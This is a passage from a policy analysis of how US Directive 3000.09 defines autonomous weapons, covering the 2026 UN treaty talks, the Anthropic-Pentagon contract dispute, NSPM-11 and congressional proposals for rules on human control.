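The British group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, so "meaningful" is open to some of the same complaints as "appropriate". The dispute is mainly about whether to use the word "control" or "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon from doing harm. The 2023 directive deleted several references to control, including one to losing control of a system to unauthorized parties. The defense official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

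Suppose a commander wants to release a munition to attack any tank of one model within 20 kilometers over the next six hours, in an area that includes villages. Under the directive, the commander can make the necessary judgment before launch. Reviewers check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, but the directive sets no maximum for either. It also does not require anyone to watch the munition or be able to recall it, so a well-tested weapon could continue its attack after jamming cut its communications link.

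The ICRC's conditions would probably rule out this mission. They would limit the munition to targets that are military by nature, restrict how long it may operate, over how wide an area and how often it may strike, and confine it to situations where civilians are not present. They also call for a human to supervise it and be able to intervene in time. To comply, the commander might have to choose a stretch of front line without villages, cut the flight to an hour and assign someone to call off the attack if a bus appeared.

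The December 2025 UN draft falls between these positions. It refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and says that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, and it should operate within a defined perimeter, against military objects only. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralize itself. The commander could therefore send the munition beyond radio range if it had a reliable self-destruct mechanism. For most of these measures, the draft uses "should", which is weaker than "must".

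The stricter standard has a military disadvantage. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, and a weapon that needs a working link is least useful where jamming is heavy. Its advantage is that someone can act on information that arrives after launch. That seems very valuable during a six-hour flight near villages and matters much less during a few minutes over open sea.

### The US alternative to a treaty

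The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a common code of conduct won little support at the UN talks, according to Human Rights Watch. In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. It published a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

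The declaration applies much of the directive's approach to other countries' forces. It describes autonomy as a system "operating without further human intervention after activation", and it calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, trained personnel and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It also says senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons.

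The declaration is broader than the directive because it covers all military AI, including software not used in weapons. It is also weaker because it does not sort weapons into classes or name the officials who must approve them, and it is not legally binding. A government that endorses it could still build an autonomous weapon that targets people. The critics therefore see it as repeating the directive's main defects internationally. Its advantage is that dozens of governments endorsed it within two years, while the UN talks had gone on for nearly a decade without producing a treaty.

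### Where the talks stand

In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later the number was 76, including a majority (70) of the convention's members, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

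The group finished its report early on 5 September 2026, and 128 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. This is a gain for treaty supporters, since the United States had repeatedly objected to the word "control". But Human Rights Watch says US and Russian demands weakened other provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and reliability. It also covers only the law of war, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

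The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Guterres urged delegates to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto.

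*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the fullest account of what followed. By Thursday evening, the disputed text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during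 the week, but only Russia for refusing the final compromises.

Votes in the General Assembly look much more favorable to a treaty. The first resolution on these weapons passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favor, and the second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States supported both but voted against the third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots.

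These totals overstate support for a ban. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A government could vote for the resolution without accepting any particular prohibition. The number of states that support starting negotiations, 76, is a better measure, although those states do not all want the same rules.

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal limits will now have to pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions that way, so a willing group could write a stronger text without Russian or American consent. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a similar agreement on autonomous weapons would probably begin without them too.

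## Whether the definition still fits, and who should change it

A treaty would not change the rules for American weapons unless the United States joined it, so any new definition has to come from the U.S. government. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions. People who want a change disagree about what is wrong. Some think the definition covers too much, some think its boundary is too vague, and others think the Pentagon reads it too narrowly.

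### How much the definition covers

Some philosophers complain that the definition covers far more weapons than many of its users think, and that opponents in the debate therefore often argue about different things. Horowitz gave Schneider evidence of this breadth in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, saying that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s and that many of these systems run simple deterministic programs.

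The directive's definition is so broad that some moral arguments against autonomous weapons apply to only part of the category. The claim that no machine should choose a person to kill doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles, and the worry that nobody can predict a learning system doesn't apply to a gun that follows fixed rules.

The definition classifies weapons by who chose the target, not by how dangerous they are or how closely people watch them. Horowitz describes a missile that a pilot fires at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. He classes it as semi-autonomous. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous, although a sailor may be standing by to stop it.

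The complaint that the definition is too broad is a weak criticism of the directive itself. A broad definition does little harm when it leads to testing and, for some weapons, senior review, and the exemptions already cover most of the familiar defensive guns. Limiting the definition to weapons that learn would exclude the Harpy, even though it can attack a radar that no person chose. The breadth becomes a problem when someone borrows the term and prohibits everything it covers.

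### One drone, two classes

A more serious fault is that the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do and semi-autonomous ones by what they are "intended" to do. A drone whose software can run everything from search to strike therefore fits both definitions if the unit's procedures require the operator to approve each target. Whether any senior official reviews the drone may depend on which definition is applied.

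Anduril's Altius has been described in conflicting ways. Its operator reportedly approves each engagement, but according to Just Security, the company has also marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised instead of semi-autonomous. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is harder to classify because the facts are disputed. Its maker, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous there. STM rejects that description.

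Jamming produces the same ambiguity in Ukraine. Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack alone if they lose their link in the last kilometer, using a stored library of permitted targets. Whether such a drone is semi-autonomous can depend on what happens during the flight. If the pilot had already picked out a truck and the drone keeps flying at it, the drone is semi-autonomous, but if it loses the truck and attacks another vehicle that matches the library, it has selected a target itself.

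Noah Tan concludes in the Just Security article that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the decision to let it act alone. This describes current practice well, but it is a risky basis for a review because a commander under pressure can reverse that decision in minutes without changing the software. The 2023 rules on weapons with an autonomous mode and on changes to exempt weapons partly guard against this, but they leave a gap for drones that are able to act alone and are kept from doing so only by procedures. The department could close the gap by classifying a weapon according to what it would do if its crew ignored those procedures. More drones would then need senior review, and manufacturers would have a reason to build in technical locks.

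Tan also asks how tightly an operator must define a target group. In his example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. He doubts that the original human judgment still covers a search for each tank, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be accountable for an unlawful strike during that search.

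Most of the answer is already in the directive's rule on engagements that a weapon cannot complete as intended. If the commander intended the swarm to attack only the formation, it should break off or seek further input. If the commander also intended it to search for any tank nearby, the swarm was selecting targets from the beginning and is autonomous. Cases like these support Tan's view that the directive needs an update rather than an overhaul, because a few worked examples would settle them without changing the core definition.

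### Software that assigns targets to many weapons

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want a larger change. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, when the software that directs it is taking over the important choices. They estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A single small attack drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and relies on a battlefield program called Delta to combine their video, prevent collisions and share a common map. Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually make decisions throughout an attack, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon.

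Their definition of "autonomous weapon system" would cover both munitions and the software that directs them, if either can select and engage targets without further human action.

Suppose a program analyzes video from fifty drones, assigns each one a vehicle to attack, and sends out the orders. If no person approves the assignments, the directive's present wording already covers the program and the drones together, because they select and engage targets without an operator. Each drone looks semi-autonomous on its own because it attacks only the target it was assigned, but the directive reserves the choice of target for a human operator.

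The danger is that officials could review the parts of such an arrangement separately. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program office could call the software a planning tool and the drones semi-autonomous, and neither would go to the three senior officials. The update could prevent this with one sentence that makes software that assigns targets part of the weapon system.

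The CSIS paper also describes the proposal more loosely, saying the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include a program that sorts satellite pictures, even though it neither selects nor engages targets. Reviewers would have far more to read and less time for each case.

No version of the definition covers software that only recommends targets to a person who approves them. Horowitz worries about such software more than about rogue drone swarms. His example is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program that gathers intelligence for senior commanders and may come to recommend increasingly specific courses of action. Commanders may trust such advice more than its record justifies, and they may not receive the training that restrains soldiers in the field. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,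 American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that outdated data had reportedly labeled a military facility. The article does not establish that AI chose the school, but such an error can happen without an autonomous weapon, so even a perfect definition of the term would not prevent it.

### What loose terms cost in the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two contractual limits, on "fully autonomous weapons" and on domestic mass surveillance. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) recounts that the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and, when Anthropic refused to drop the limits,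 designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. By June the two sides were in a legal battle.

Horowitz objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". He says that nobody knows what it means and that others repeat it because Anthropic used it. The directive has no such class. The phrase could mean every autonomous weapon system, including a supervised gun that defends a ship, or only weapons that nobody supervises, or only those that attack people. A company and a customer could agree to the same sentence with different weapons in mind. Even writers who care about definitions can be inconsistent about full autonomy. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

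Officials have also misdescribed the directive. While the update was pending, a defense official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Allen had found the same misreading among officers four years earlier.

Horowitz thinks Anthropic's underlying position was reasonable. As he describes it, the company accepted that autonomous weapons can make sense but thought large language models were not reliable enough to run them. He agrees about the models. As far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking for such weapons, so the two sides were fighting over a request the Pentagon might make later.

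He also has some sympathy for a proposed distinction between models that run in the cloud and models that run on the weapon itself. He reasons that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model available only through the cloud could not power one. This works for a missile that flies alone, but less well for the fifty drones, which could receive their targets over a link from a model in a distant data center. The definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene and does not mention communications. A company that relied on the cloud distinction might therefore still find its model being used to select targets.

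Better terms would have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. Schneider suspects that surveillance was the real sticking point, since the parties could have agreed on wording about weapons. The Pentagon also objected to a vendor setting any limits on lawful use, however precise. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, considers it unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set those limits.

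### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sided with the government on one part of this question. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions.

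The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must account for the changing capabilities of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not specify which definition to change or whether senior review is one of the unnecessary barriers, so an official could cite it to support either a stricter or a looser directive.

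The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. No new text had become public by early December, so there is no new definition to compare with the 2023 one. Hegseth may still have met the deadline, since the department could have finished an update without publishing it. The law requires the department to explain any change to the defense committees, but not to the public.

Horowitz had expected an update and thought it sensible. He told NOTUS that the 2023 version was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he doubts whether this administration will feel bound by the accountability it promised in its own memorandum.

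### Who wants the rules in law

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons to make allies close their bases or airspace to the United States. Two of his questions were about software that recommends targets, which the directive's definitions do not cover. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

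The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version is much shorter. *The NDAA* (Liang and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) compares the two versions.

| Subject | House committee's text | Senate committee's text |
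|---|---|---|
| Method | Orders the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year of enactment | Writes detailed rules into statute, including the existing review process |
| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates a use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Weapon design | Largely left to the Pentagon | Supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe, records of how it selected targets |

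The Senate text would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and would forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. Read literally, its design rules would change the directive's scheme considerably. Every covered weapon would have to allow supervision and termination, so every autonomous weapon system would become an operator-supervised one. A munition that keeps searching for targets after it loses its communications link would be hard to build lawfully, though much would depend on the final wording. The text still doesn't define "appropriate". It lists features of the machine but doesn't specify what the commander has to know before using it.

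The executive branch's case against detailed law is mainly about speed. The memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for oversight. Hegseth's January strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can become outdated within six months. A department that reviews its directive every year can respond to such changes, while Congress may take years to fix a bad clause.

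But the department's power to correct a rule quickly also lets it weaken one quickly, and Gallego fears this will happen to the testing rules. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could turn parts of the directive into law while letting the Pentagon waive them when necessary, or could make the law expire after one or two years. They find it unclear whether the directive's existing waiver would survive the Senate draft, which does not directly address it. Horowitz, who helped write a flexible policy, nonetheless favors a law that puts a human at the center of decisions about force. That seems the best part to legislate, because a duty to name the responsible commander will not become outdated as the technology changes, whereas a rule about manual control might.

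The provisions then became caught up in unrelated disputes. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voting law (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong rules in the bill. By mid-November, Republicans had only weeks left before a Democratic majority took over (Brest, 2026, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*). By the start of December, no final text had settled what would happen to the weapons provisions.

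### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Meanwhile, Hegseth is reorganizing the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo, dated 30 November, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability.

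A new unified combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill includes that authorization, which Liang describes as a mandate and the committee describes as permission. According to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

The command would leave the definition unchanged and would still be subject to the directive, which applies to combatant commands as well as the services. It could change who submits weapons for review. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", so the same organization might help buy autonomous weapons, write the doctrine for them and press for their rapid use. The three senior officials would still have to approve any weapons that are not exempt, and they would probably receive more designs at once.

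The new command would also be a logical place to put software that directs drones from every service. The CSIS paper proposed that role for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office that began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. If the new command takes on that work, officials will have to decide whether a program that assigns targets to thousands of drones is itself part of a weapon system.
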